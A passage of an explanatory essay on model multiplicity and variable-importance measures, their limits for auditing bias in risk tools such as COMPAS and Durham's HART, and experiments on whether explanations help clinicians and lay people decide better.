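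Hertel and colleagues say that readers should interpret importance only in the context of a particular algorithm. One reason is that each algorithm came with its own importance measure, so the rankings could have differed even if the models had used the predictors in the same way. The study can't separate differences between the measures from differences between the models. Some predictors also overlapped, such as self-injury over the past month and over the patient's lifetime. An importance measure may give the lifetime count a high score and recent self-injury a low one, even if recent self-injury matters clinically.

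Even the top predictor can differ between models. In *Early detection of type 2 diabetes mellitus using machine learning-based prediction models*, a record of high blood sugar ranked first in three of four models and outside the top ten in the fourth. In *Prospective prediction of first onset of major depressive disorder in midlife*, however, neuroticism ranked first in all four models, and age and sex were also important in each.

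Agreement across models can help identify predictors that will work elsewhere. In *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance*, Kornblith, Singh and colleagues (2022) examined a seven-item rule for identifying children who are unlikely to need treatment for an abdominal injury after an accident. Using data on 12,044 children, they developed several alternative rules and found that three of the seven items were consistently important: signs of trauma to the abdominal wall, reduced consciousness and abdominal tenderness. They then tested the original rule on 2,188 children from other hospitals. These three items identified 60 of the 62 children who needed treatment, and adding the other four did not identify any more.

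Concluding that doctors can ignore those four items would be risky. In the original data, a rule without them would have missed 11 more of the roughly 200 children who needed treatment. At that rate, we would expect only about three more misses among the 62, so the second group was too small to show whether doctors need the items. An item can be unstable across models and still identify a few patients that the other items would miss.

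### Combining many models

If one model's ranking is unreliable, researchers can use many models instead. They can measure each variable's importance in every model and study the spread of scores, or average the models' predictions and measure importance in the combined model.

Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, take the first approach but also account for chance variation between data sets. They drew 500 random resamples from one set of 124 cases and found all the good models for each. The number of good models per resample ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, a predictor's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, so some good models didn't rely on it. In another, the same predictor's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model relied on it.

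Their method therefore works as follows:

1. Draw many resamples of the data, with replacement.
2. Find the Rashomon set for each resample.
3. Calculate the predictor's importance in every model in each set.
4. For each possible score *k*, find the share of good models that score the predictor at *k* or below, and average this share over the resamples.

The result is a distribution, so a researcher can report a typical score and how much it varies, which is much more informative than one model's score. In the two-copy example, if the weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the models give the first copy an importance below 0.5 and half give it between 0.5 and 2. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends the method for its stability, and argues that having many good models makes it more likely that a simple one is among them.

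To draw conclusions about the outcome itself, Donnelly and colleagues have to assume that if a model is about as accurate as the true process, each variable is about as important in the model as in the process. They argue that this is realistic for several kinds of model, including linear ones. The assumption fails for the two copies of the record. Suppose a judge sees only the first agency's copy, so only that copy affects the outcome. Its true importance is then 2 and the other's is 0, but every model in the set predicts equally well, so we can't tell from the data which one is right. The method also requires a list of all the good models, which is feasible for small decision trees but not for a forest with millions of decision points.

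Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, argue for averaging the predictions first. Their main case is importance measured by refitting without the predictor. They show that

error in importance(*j*) = excess error without *j* − excess error with *j* + sampling noise

where excess error is how much worse a trained model is than the best possible one. Averaging the importance scores of many models reduces the noise but leaves the excess errors as they were. Averaging their predictions produces a better model, which reduces the excess errors too. If *B* models have predictions with correlation ρ, and their shared bias cancels out, the part of the importance error due to excess error shrinks by a factor of

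ρ + (1 − ρ)/*B*

With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, it falls to 55% of its former size.

Paillard and colleagues supported this with simulations in which they knew the right answer. They also predicted body mass index from blood proteins in 46,382 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. A combination of ten models explained 62% of the variance, compared with 54% for a typical single model. Two proteins with known links to insulin and body fat stood out in the combined model. When they averaged the separate models' scores instead, they could hardly distinguish those proteins' importance from zero.

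How much averaging models helps depends on the importance measure. Permutation importance uses the same model before and after shuffling, so most of the excess error cancels out and averaging makes little difference. Averaging also can't resolve an ambiguity in the data. In the two-copy example, the averaged model gives each copy a weight of one half and an importance of 0.5, while the average of the separate scores is 0.67. Every model was already as accurate as possible, so there is no excess error to remove and no reason to prefer either number.

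Paillard and colleagues have the better argument when a researcher wants one accurate estimate and the models are imperfect. A distribution is more useful when the researcher needs to know how much the answer depends on the choice of model. For single predictions, Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations among several models and treating an explanation as unreliable when the average is below 0.5. An additional model agreed 89% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34% of the time when it was below 0.5. The thresholds came from the same data as these percentages, so they may work less well on other data.

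### Auditing a model for race or sex

Some audits pass or fail a model according to whether a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, appears near the top of its importance ranking. This can mislead auditors. Thackshanaramana compared logistic regression and gradient boosting on 200 people in an income data set who received the same prediction from both models. Logistic regression consistently ranked education, sex and age highest, while gradient boosting ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest. An auditor using these rankings would flag the regression for sex and pass the boosted model. But the relationship column includes the values "husband" and "wife", so the boosted model may have been using it as a proxy for sex.

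A developer could exploit this without hiding anything in the code. If several models are equally accurate, the developer can choose one that gives most of the weight to a close substitute for race and very little to race itself. The published ranking of variables would be accurate, but the people the model is used to assess might be no better off.

Multiplicity is a weak defence for a model that uses a protected characteristic. If the deployed regression relies on sex, it makes no difference to the applicants that another model wouldn't have. If anything, an equally accurate alternative counts against the developer, because it suggests that the reliance was unnecessary. Model class reliance can show whether such an alternative exists, since a range that starts at zero means that at least one good model doesn't depend on the characteristic. The analyst still has to check whether that model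 relies on substitutes for it.

An auditor with access to the deployed model has better tests than a ranking of variables, and can run them without knowing what other models would predict. Changing the recorded sex in each file and rerunning the model will show whether it uses sex directly. Comparing predictions and error rates between men and women can reveal differences that arise through other columns.

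Auditors often don't have access to the model they are examining. Fisher and colleagues tried to get around this for COMPAS by training flexible models to predict the COMPAS score itself from public records, then calculating how much the good imitations could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and possible substitutes for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. Their conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, which outsiders can't check. Even a factor that is far from dominant can also change the result for some defendants.

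Even a sound audit applies only to the model tested, so each of Philadelphia's three later models would have needed its own audit.

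## What can the decision-maker not do without an explanation?

An officer, judge or parole board usually has one file and one forecast, while an auditor can test a model on thousands of files. These decision-makers can act on the forecast without knowing how the model produced it, but it is then much harder for them to notice a wrong input, recognise a case unlike those the model learned from, add facts the model lacks without counting anything twice, and give reasons that someone else can review.

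### Noticing a wrong input

COMPAS, the proprietary score that many US courts and parole boards use, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin points out that if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all assessments will contain at least one error. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 73%. Under the same assumptions, a model with 34 inputs would have an error in about 29% of assessments.

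An importance ranking can help staff with limited time start by checking the inputs that usually matter most. But it doesn't show them which errors matter for a particular person. If a man has nine prior convictions and a clerk enters eight, the forecast will probably stay the same, however high prior convictions rank. An error in a low-ranked predictor can change the forecast if the trees' votes were almost evenly split.

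People also have to spot an error before they can correct it. If an officer reads that a model flagged a man mainly for his three gun convictions, the officer may remember that he has only one. A report that gun convictions rank third in importance across all cases would give the officer no particular reason to check the man's file.

According to the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, who wrote about the case in 2017, the parole board in New York State turned down a prisoner named Glenn Rodriguez in 2016 because of a high COMPAS score, despite his nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Rodriguez found that one of the inputs to the score was wrong. But the company that owns COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the input had affected his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it. He went back to the board in 2017 with the same score and won parole.

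Most of the harm to Rodriguez came from secrecy. Even if COMPAS were as complex as the Philadelphia forest, anyone with access to it could have entered the corrected answer and compared the two scores without understanding either calculation.

### Recognising an unusual case

Durham Constabulary, a police force in the north-east of England, built a random forest called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) for its custody officers. After an arrest, these officers decide whether to bail, hold or prosecute the person, or deal with them out of court. Like Philadelphia's later models, HART labels people high risk if it predicts they will commit a serious offence within two years. It labels them moderate risk if it predicts only less serious offences, and low risk if it predicts none. Privacy International's *Durham Constabulary experiments with predictive policing* describes how the force used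 HART to refer people to Checkpoint, a programme offering an alternative to prosecution.

The main evidence on HART's accuracy comes from a master's thesis, *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers* (Urwin, 2016). Urwin worked for the force, and her supervisor, Geoffrey Barnes, had helped to create the model, so the evidence isn't independent. HART had 509 trees and 34 predictors, and its developers trained it on about 104,000 custody events from 2008 to 2012.

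The data came from Durham's own records, so a man with a long criminal record in Leeds who had just moved to Durham could appear to have none. An officer who knew that prior offending ranked high in the model might even find the man's low-risk forecast more convincing.

Urwin examined nine cases from 2013, six of which HART got wrong. In seven of the nine, national police databases held information that the model lacked, such as a fuller criminal record, intelligence reports, or warnings about violence or mental health. For one of these suspects, 454 of the 509 trees voted for low risk. Police later arrested that suspect for rape, though they took no further action. (HART's developers counted arrests as offences, whatever happened afterwards.)

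Another suspect got 198 votes for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high. The forecast was low, even though 311 of the 509 trees had voted for moderate or high risk. Police later charged this suspect with arson with intent to endanger life and grievous bodily harm, and a court acquitted them.

Seeing the votes would have alerted officers to the problem in the second case but not the first. Every tree puts every file in some final group, so nearly all the trees can vote the same way on someone even if the training data contain hardly anyone similar or the file leaves out the most important facts. An importance ranking would not have alerted officers to the problem with either suspect.

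The whole population can also change after training. Urwin ran HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013 and compared the forecasts with what happened over the next two years:

| | Estimate from the training data | Result for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts that were correct | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Serious offenders whom HART had forecast as high risk | 72.6% | 52.8% |
| High-risk forecasts that a serious offence followed | 48.5% | 33.8% |
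| Low-risk forecasts that a serious offence followed | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Urwin suggests that crime had changed, since recorded violence and sexual offences were rising. That may be part of the reason, but the share of suspects with a new serious offence rose only from 11.2% to 11.9%. The original estimates may also have been too optimistic. The developers trained HART on arrests rather than people, so they may have tested a tree on one of a suspect's arrests after training it on another.

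She stresses the last row of the table and concludes that the force can be 98% sure of avoiding the worst mistake, a low-risk forecast for someone who goes on to commit a serious offence. The figure is right for people with low-risk forecasts, 108 of whom committed one. But about 726 other people who committed serious offences had moderate-risk forecasts. Custody officers couldn't have seen any of this decline in a ranking calculated from the training data.

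### Adding facts without counting them twice

Decision-makers often have information that a model doesn't use, and they have to combine it with the model's prediction. COMPAS, for example, does not include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many of them don't know it is left out.

Suppose a model puts a man's risk of a serious offence at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. An officer knows that police arrested him last week, and believes that a recent arrest doubles the odds. The rule for updating the estimate is

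new odds = old odds × P(arrest | offends, facts in the score) / P(arrest | doesn't offend, facts in the score)

The fraction is 2 if the score doesn't reflect the arrest at all, and 1 if the score reflects it fully, because the arrest then adds nothing. If related facts in the file already account for part of the effect, the fraction might be about 1.4.

| How far the score reflects the arrest | Correct estimate | Estimate if the officer doubles the odds | Estimate if the officer leaves the score alone |
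|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 33% | 33% | 20% |
| Partly | 26% | 33% | 20% |
| Fully | 20% | 33% | 20% |

The officer doesn't know which row applies, so neither policy is safe. If the force treats anyone above 30% as high risk, counting the arrest twice would be enough to put this man in that group.

In the simplest cases, a list of inputs with the date of the latest records would show an officer whether the model had already counted a recent arrest. An importance ranking can make the officer more likely to count it twice. HART's inputs included the number of earlier custody events, the time since the last one, the number of prior offences and the time since the last offence. These overlap, so each could have a low permutation importance even if recent trouble with the police had a large effect on the forecasts. An officer who saw "years since last custody event" near the bottom of a chart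 might conclude that the model had hardly used it, and count the arrest again.

Partial overlap is harder to deal with. HART counted the intelligence reports police held on a suspect but ignored what was in them. The average was about 2 reports for people it forecast as low risk and 71 for those it forecast as high risk. Suppose an officer has read a report that a suspect carries a knife. The content is new information, but the report is already in the count. To adjust the suspect's forecast properly, the officer would need to know how much the count contributed to it and what the model would have predicted with a lower count.

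In autumn 2016, Durham also had its officers make their own forecast for each suspect without seeing HART's. Across 888 custody events, officers and HART agreed 56% of the time, not much more than the 45% expected by chance given how often each used each category. Of the 134 suspects HART rated as high risk, officers rated only 14 the same way.

Urwin didn't test whether officers were right when they disagreed with the forecast. But an officer who disagrees needs to know whether the model picked up something the officer missed or lacks information the officer has. The officer can't tell from the forecast alone, and so doesn't know whether to move towards it or away from it.

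### What happened when a parole board got forecasts

The best field evidence comes from Pennsylvania's parole board, which tried out forecasts from a random forest with 15 predictors. Members saw whether the model predicted an arrest for violence, an arrest for another crime, or no arrest, and whether the forecast's reliability was low, medium or high. They saw no explanation of the forecast.

*An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) examined 35,842 cases from October 2012 to July 2014. The board had forecasts for only some prisoners because staff couldn't always prepare the data before the interview. Berk and Fink argue that which prisoners had forecasts was close to random. Prisoners with and without forecasts were similar in most respects, but 54% of those with forecasts had a violence flag on their file, compared with 34% of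 those without.

The board paroled 61% of prisoners without forecasts and 58% of those with them. The forecasts had a larger effect on some groups. Among prisoners at their first scheduled parole interview whose current conviction wasn't for violence, the results for high-reliability forecasts were:

| Forecast | Paroled when the board couldn't see the forecast | Paroled when it could |
|---|---|---|
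| No arrest | 70% | 73% |
| Arrest for violence | 54% | 39% |

The board was already less likely to release the second group without seeing the forecasts. Berk and Fink attribute this to the board and the forest using much of the same information, such as behaviour in prison. Seeing the forecast reduced the release rate by another 15 percentage points. The forecast may have helped members combine the facts better, or they may have counted a prisoner's misconduct twice, once from the file and again through the forecast. Members had no way to check which they were doing. Among prisoners whose current conviction was for violence, the equivalent rates were 40% and 41%, so there was no sign of an extra effect.

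Berk and Fink found that the usual facts had weaker statistical links with the decisions when the analysis also included the forecasts. They take this to mean that members gave those facts less weight once they had forecasts. But the links would weaken whenever a forecast overlaps with the facts it comes from, so the finding is weak evidence that members avoided counting the same facts twice.

The researchers also asked whether the forecasts changed whom the board released. They trained one forest to imitate decisions made with forecasts and another to imitate decisions made without them, then applied both to the same prisoners. For prisoners at their first scheduled interview, the two forests disagreed about 13% of the time. In other groups the figure ranged from 7% to 30%. However, each forest reproduced only about 70% of the board's real decisions for the first group, so the two would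 probably have disagreed about some prisoners even if the forecasts had had no effect.

For re-arrests, Berk and Fink compared 27,646 people released before and after the forecasts became available, and followed each for two years. They fitted a trend over time and looked for a sudden change when the forecasts began. The odds of an arrest for violence while under supervision fell by 34%, and those of an arrest for another crime fell by 9%. They estimate that the forecasts prevented about 150 arrests for violence and 200 for other crimes.

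These figures are encouraging but uncertain. The results were clear only for prisoners at their first scheduled interview. Among people who had already violated parole, violent arrests appeared to rise, though that could be chance. The size of the effect also depended heavily on how the researchers estimated the trend. Other changes at about the same time could have contributed, and Berk and Fink mention that the board may already have begun to weigh risk factors differently.

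If the fall in violent arrests is real, a forecast without an explanation can still improve decisions on average. But that average leaves out people the board refused to release because of a wrong input, since people who stay in prison can't show that they would have kept out of trouble.

### Giving reasons that someone can review

In a democracy, people should be able to challenge officials whose decisions have serious consequences. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues that a legitimate system gives people both grounds to trust its decision-makers and a real ability to distrust them. To give a reason that someone can review, a decision-maker has to name a fact about the case and link it to the decision, so that a reviewer can check the fact and question the link.

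"The model rated him high risk, and age and prior offending are its most important predictors" doesn't meet that standard, because an official could write it about everyone with a high-risk forecast. An official also has trouble rejecting a forecast, because there is no stated reason to argue against.

The best-known legal test of this problem is *State v. Loomis*. Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had referred to his high COMPAS scores, and he couldn't examine how the company calculated them. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed courts to keep using COMPAS if judges are warned, among other things, that the method is secret, the scores are based on data about groups, and studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. The court also said that judges can't use a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

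The court noted that Loomis could check the answers that went into his score. Rodriguez could also check his, but it helped him little. The warnings have a similar weakness, because a judge who reads that a score may be unreliable for some groups still doesn't know whether to adjust this defendant's score, in which direction or by how much.

Publishing COMPAS would have let Loomis's lawyers rerun it with different inputs. The judge could also have explained the score in court if the formula was short, but could still have said little about how the model reached it if COMPAS was a random forest like HART.

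HART was opaque in both ways. Kent, Fazel and colleagues describe it as proprietary in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (2026) and say that, as far as they know, its code isn't public. But Urwin's thesis lists its predictors, and that was enough for people to start arguing about one of them, the suspect's postcode.

Urwin told Motherboard that postcodes were a "good predictor", and that HART used only the first four characters. Critics worried that postcodes stood in for poverty. Fair Trials, a campaign group, quotes a 2017 study of HART that warned of a feedback loop: if police concentrate on the areas with the most high-risk forecasts, they will arrest more people there, and those arrests could raise future forecasts for those areas. Durham also bought marketing profiles of postcodes from the credit-checking company Experian. In the BBC's *Durham police criticised over 'crude'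 profiling*, Experian replied that the information came largely from surveys and public data, and that it tried to avoid stereotypes. Durham later removed some of the postcode data.

Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, according to Police Professional's *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, or in 2021, according to Kent and colleagues. Both report that the force said it stopped because of the resources it needed to keep updating the model and meet ethical and legal standards. Fair Trials found that HART had assessed more than 12,000 people by then.

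Urwin and Barnes, who were both closely involved with HART, had already accepted that such tools need limits. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2017), which they co-wrote, supports controlled, time-limited trials of unproven tools. It also concludes that some decisions affect people so seriously that algorithms should not influence them at all.

### Are human judgments any easier to explain?

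Defenders of these models often reply that people can't reliably explain their own judgments either. Kent and colleagues complain that critics of algorithms often forget that the alternative is human judgment, with its own "inscrutable bias and inaccuracy". They cite a study in which judges were more lenient shortly after a meal break, which no judge would give as a reason. (Critics of that study have pointed out that the order of the cases wasn't random.) They also cite a review of 31 studies that directly compared risk tools with unstructured human judgment, and say the evidence generally favours the tools.

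The reply is right that an officer's stated reasons may not be the real ones. In one respect a model is even easier to examine than an officer, because an analyst can give it two files that differ in a single fact and compare the results. An officer who has seen the first file can't judge the second afresh.

An officer's stated reason can be useful to a reviewer even if it isn't how the officer actually reached the decision. An officer who writes "two previous robberies" has made a claim that a supervisor can check against the file. If someone else committed the robberies, the officer has to find another reason or change the decision. A forecast with a general ranking of variables gives no reason specific to the case that a supervisor could check in this way.

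The reply also makes the wrong comparison, because the forecast didn't replace the officer in Durham or the board in Pennsylvania. People still made the decisions, so any flaws in human judgment remained, and they also had to work out how much weight to give an unexplained number. The fair comparison is between people deciding with the forecast and people deciding without it. Pennsylvania's results suggest the forecast may have been worth having there. In Durham, any advantage over officers' own forecasts was apparently small, judging by Police Professional's report.

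Evidence that statistics beat intuition isn't evidence for black boxes. Kent and colleagues' own examples include OASys, a tool used by probation services in England and Wales that relies on simpler regression models. Urwin describes a review of 136 studies in which statistical prediction generally did at least as well as experts. The experts did better in only eight, usually because they had information that the model lacked. So human judgment is often most valuable when someone has to add a fact to a forecast, which is very hard to do well without knowing what the forecast already includes.

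## Do people decide better when they are shown importance scores?

An officer who learns why a model flagged someone might spot a mistake in the file or just find the flag more convincing. Researchers have tested what people, mostly clinicians, do with explanations. They have usually shown an explanation of a single prediction, such as a SHAP attribution or a heat map on an image, so there is little direct evidence about general rankings like the Philadelphia chart.

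The findings are easy to misread because studies often merge four different outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers usually measure it |
|---|---|
| Liking | Ratings of how clear, useful or satisfying the explanation is |
| Trust | Agreement with statements such as "I trust the algorithm" |
| Acceptance of advice | How far people's answers move towards the model's |
| Correctness | How close people's answers are to the truth |

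People can like an explanation without trusting the model, or trust the model without changing their answer. They can also make a mistake by following the model. Many studies don't measure whether people's answers are correct, which is the only way to tell whether they decide better.

### Liking and trust

Clinicians generally like explanations and tend to like attributions most. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians five patients whom a neural network had rated at high risk of dying or needing intensive care within 24 hours. For each patient, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a rule, in random order. The rule listed a few conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the high-risk group, whatever the other measurements were.

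Participants rated each explanation from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). They also listed the five measurements they considered most important for the patient and could change the list after each explanation.

| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
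| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Average number of changes to the list | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on every measure, though the gaps were small. The last row may also favour them because they displayed 5.6 measurements on average, while the other two kinds displayed 3.8, so participants had more to react to.

Brown and colleagues recommend that developers put attributions first, and suggest that explanations can improve clinicians' decisions. Their results support the recommendation only by showing that participants preferred attributions. All five patients were high-risk according to both the model and an expert, so participants had no chance to reject a wrong prediction. The study also relied on participants' ratings of their own understanding, and didn't test whether they could predict how the model's output would change if a patient's heart rate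 fell. Counterfactuals can show that kind of change directly, which attributions often can't do.

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, found similar preferences when they interviewed 15 German cardiovascular professionals about a model that warns of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was intuitive. They valued counterfactuals for suggesting actions, but considered the rules too superficial. The rules were the least popular explanations, although they perhaps have the strongest logical case, since they approximate the sufficient sets that Marques-Silva and Huang favour.

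### How far people follow the advice

Researchers often measure acceptance by the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the model's estimate that the person moves:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a surgeon plans to order 6 units of blood for an operation, but orders 3 after a model recommends 2. The surgeon has moved 3 of the 4 units towards the recommendation, so the weight of advice is 0.75. It would be 0 if the surgeon had still ordered 6, and 1 if the surgeon had ordered 2. It is negative when people move away from the recommendation, and above 1 when they move past it.

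If the patient needs 2 units, following the advice cut the surgeon's error from 4 units to 1. If the patient needs 6, it raised the error from 0 to 3. The weight of advice is 0.75 in both cases. Averaging the weight also hides how people differ, since an average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway toward the model's advice, or that half adopted it and half ignored it.

The experiment in *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) used this measure with 63 surgeons and physicians with experience prescribing blood products before surgery. For each written case, they made a decision, saw the model's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three forms: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. Each form covered six cases, and the researchers varied the order.

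| Weight of advice | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Everyone, approximately | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

SHAP made clinicians more willing to follow the model, and adding a clinical interpretation increased their willingness by about the same amount. Faculty changed most, though there were only about 11 of them, judging by the averages. Usability ratings also rose, from 60 out of 100 with neither to 69 with SHAP and 73 with both.

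But liking and trust didn't always go with acceptance. Among clinicians in surgical departments, satisfaction, usability and trust all rose clearly from one form to the next. Their weight of advice went from 0.48 to 0.50 to 0.58, but that rise could have been due to chance. Judged by their questionnaires alone, the explanations would have seemed to work very well on them.

The experiment measured acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability, but not correctness, so it can't show whether the clinicians' final decisions were better than their first ones. The researchers suggest that their findings can guide best practice, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is better than the decision it replaces. A clinical interpretation might help doctors judge the advice, or it might just make the advice more persuasive. To distinguish these effects, the researchers would have needed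 to include some bad advice and see whether clinicians followed it less.

### Whether the answers improve

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, measured trust, acceptance and correctness separately. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally do this by measuring the head and using a growth chart, so judging by eye was unfamiliar. Participants assessed 65 images without help, then 65 with a model's estimate, and then 65 with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images.

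| | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Average error in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |

The model's estimate reduced the average error by about eight days. The explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, but this reduction and the changes in trust and weight of advice could be due to chance. Only confidence clearly rose in the last stage, and participants may have become more confident just because they were doing the task for the third time.

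The average also hides large differences between people. With the explanations, six participants became more accurate, two of them by about seven days, and four became less accurate. One participant whose error grew by more than four days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its predictions. Nothing the researchers knew about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit.

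Following the model less was a mistake here, because its average error was only 9.4 days and participants would have done better by copying it every time. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate when participants moved towards a model estimate that was more accurate than their own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was less accurate. Participants did this for 66% of images without explanations and 69% with them, a difference that could again be due to chance. When shown explanations, they failed to move towards a better estimate about twice as often as they moved towards a worse one.

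Even this measure can count a change as appropriate reliance when the change makes the answer less accurate. If the true age is 30 weeks, someone who first says 28, sees a model estimate of 31 and changes to 33 has moved closer to the model's better estimate, but their error has grown from two weeks to three.

The most encouraging results come from dermatologists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested a system whose explanations closely matched those clinicians gave themselves. It raised clinicians' trust and confidence compared with an ordinary AI system, but the gain in accuracy could have been due to chance. A later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer gain. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the model's predictions alone and 82.7% when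 they also saw explanations.

Of those 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Some of that spread is probably chance, since anyone's score varies from one set of images to the next. This is fairly good evidence that explanations in terms experts already use can help them a little. It is weaker evidence that a chart of SHAP values would help, because experts in most fields have never been trained to read one.

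### When the model is wrong

An early test gave discouraging results for the common argument that people who can see a model's reasoning will catch its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. Some saw only the apartment's features and the model's estimate. Others also saw the model's weights, a complete explanation that they could check by hand.

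People who saw the weights of a model with only two predictors were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. People who saw the weights were also worse at correcting the model when it badly misjudged an unusual apartment, and the researchers suspected information overload. The weights were an exact explanation of the model, which suggests that the imperfections of methods such as SHAP are not the only reason explanations fail.

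In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice when a model is biased. They gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with a model's predictions. Some of the predictions were deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had supposedly used. For biased predictions, the heat maps highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have revealed the bias.

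| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Showing doctors the heat maps recovered only about two of the eleven points lost because of the biased model, and even that gain could be due to chance. A hospital could not have safely relied on its doctors to notice the bias, with or without explanations.

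Over-reliance means following a model when one's own judgment would have been better. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026, studied it on a larger scale. In the study, 623 people without medical training decided whether moles in 12 photographs were melanoma or harmless. Everyone received ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Every group saw the model's prediction and its confidence, and some groups also saw either a heat map, similar images, or a written explanation.

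| Form of advice | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations did best overall, mainly because they made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong, and it was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right only half the time, written explanations would lower their accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 3.0 for the prediction alone. On these figures, written explanations beat the prediction alone only if the model is right more than about 58% of the time.

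A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations to support whatever the image model had predicted, so they didn't describe how the image model reached its diagnosis. When the image model mistook a harmless but irregular mole for melanoma, the explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. This was a plausible reason to suspect melanoma, and a lay reader had no way to know that it was a poor one in this case.

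The doctors in the same project seemed much harder to mislead. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a more difficult task, naming a skin condition from a photograph without a list of options. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and the model raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely affected their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resilience.

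That may be partly true, but doctors who are right about one time in nine have few correct answers that a wrong prediction could change. A more useful comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task and were more likely to depend on the model. MIT's account of the study, Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, goes further and reports that clinicians did best with no explanation. Their accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with written explanations, but that difference could easily be chance, as Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes.

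Written explanations did help the doctors judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 when they worked without the model. This could be valuable even if their first answers are no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask for a second opinion.

Xu and colleagues also report that the people who deferred most to the model had been the least accurate without it. Among the public, their unaided accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 72.5% for everyone else. But the study classed people as deferential if they answered incorrectly on both of the cases the model got wrong. Someone who is bad at recognising melanoma is likely to do that even without deferring to the model, so some of the link comes from the definition.

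Over-reliance can also occur with SHAP and tables of patient data. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians assessed SHAP and two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicted whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Orlowska's thesis on the same project reports that clinicians complied with 86% of the model's predictions, although only 50% were correct. They must have followed at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they followed every correct one. We can't tell how much the explanations contributed to this without knowing what the same clinicians would have done with the predictions alone.

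### Using information the model lacks

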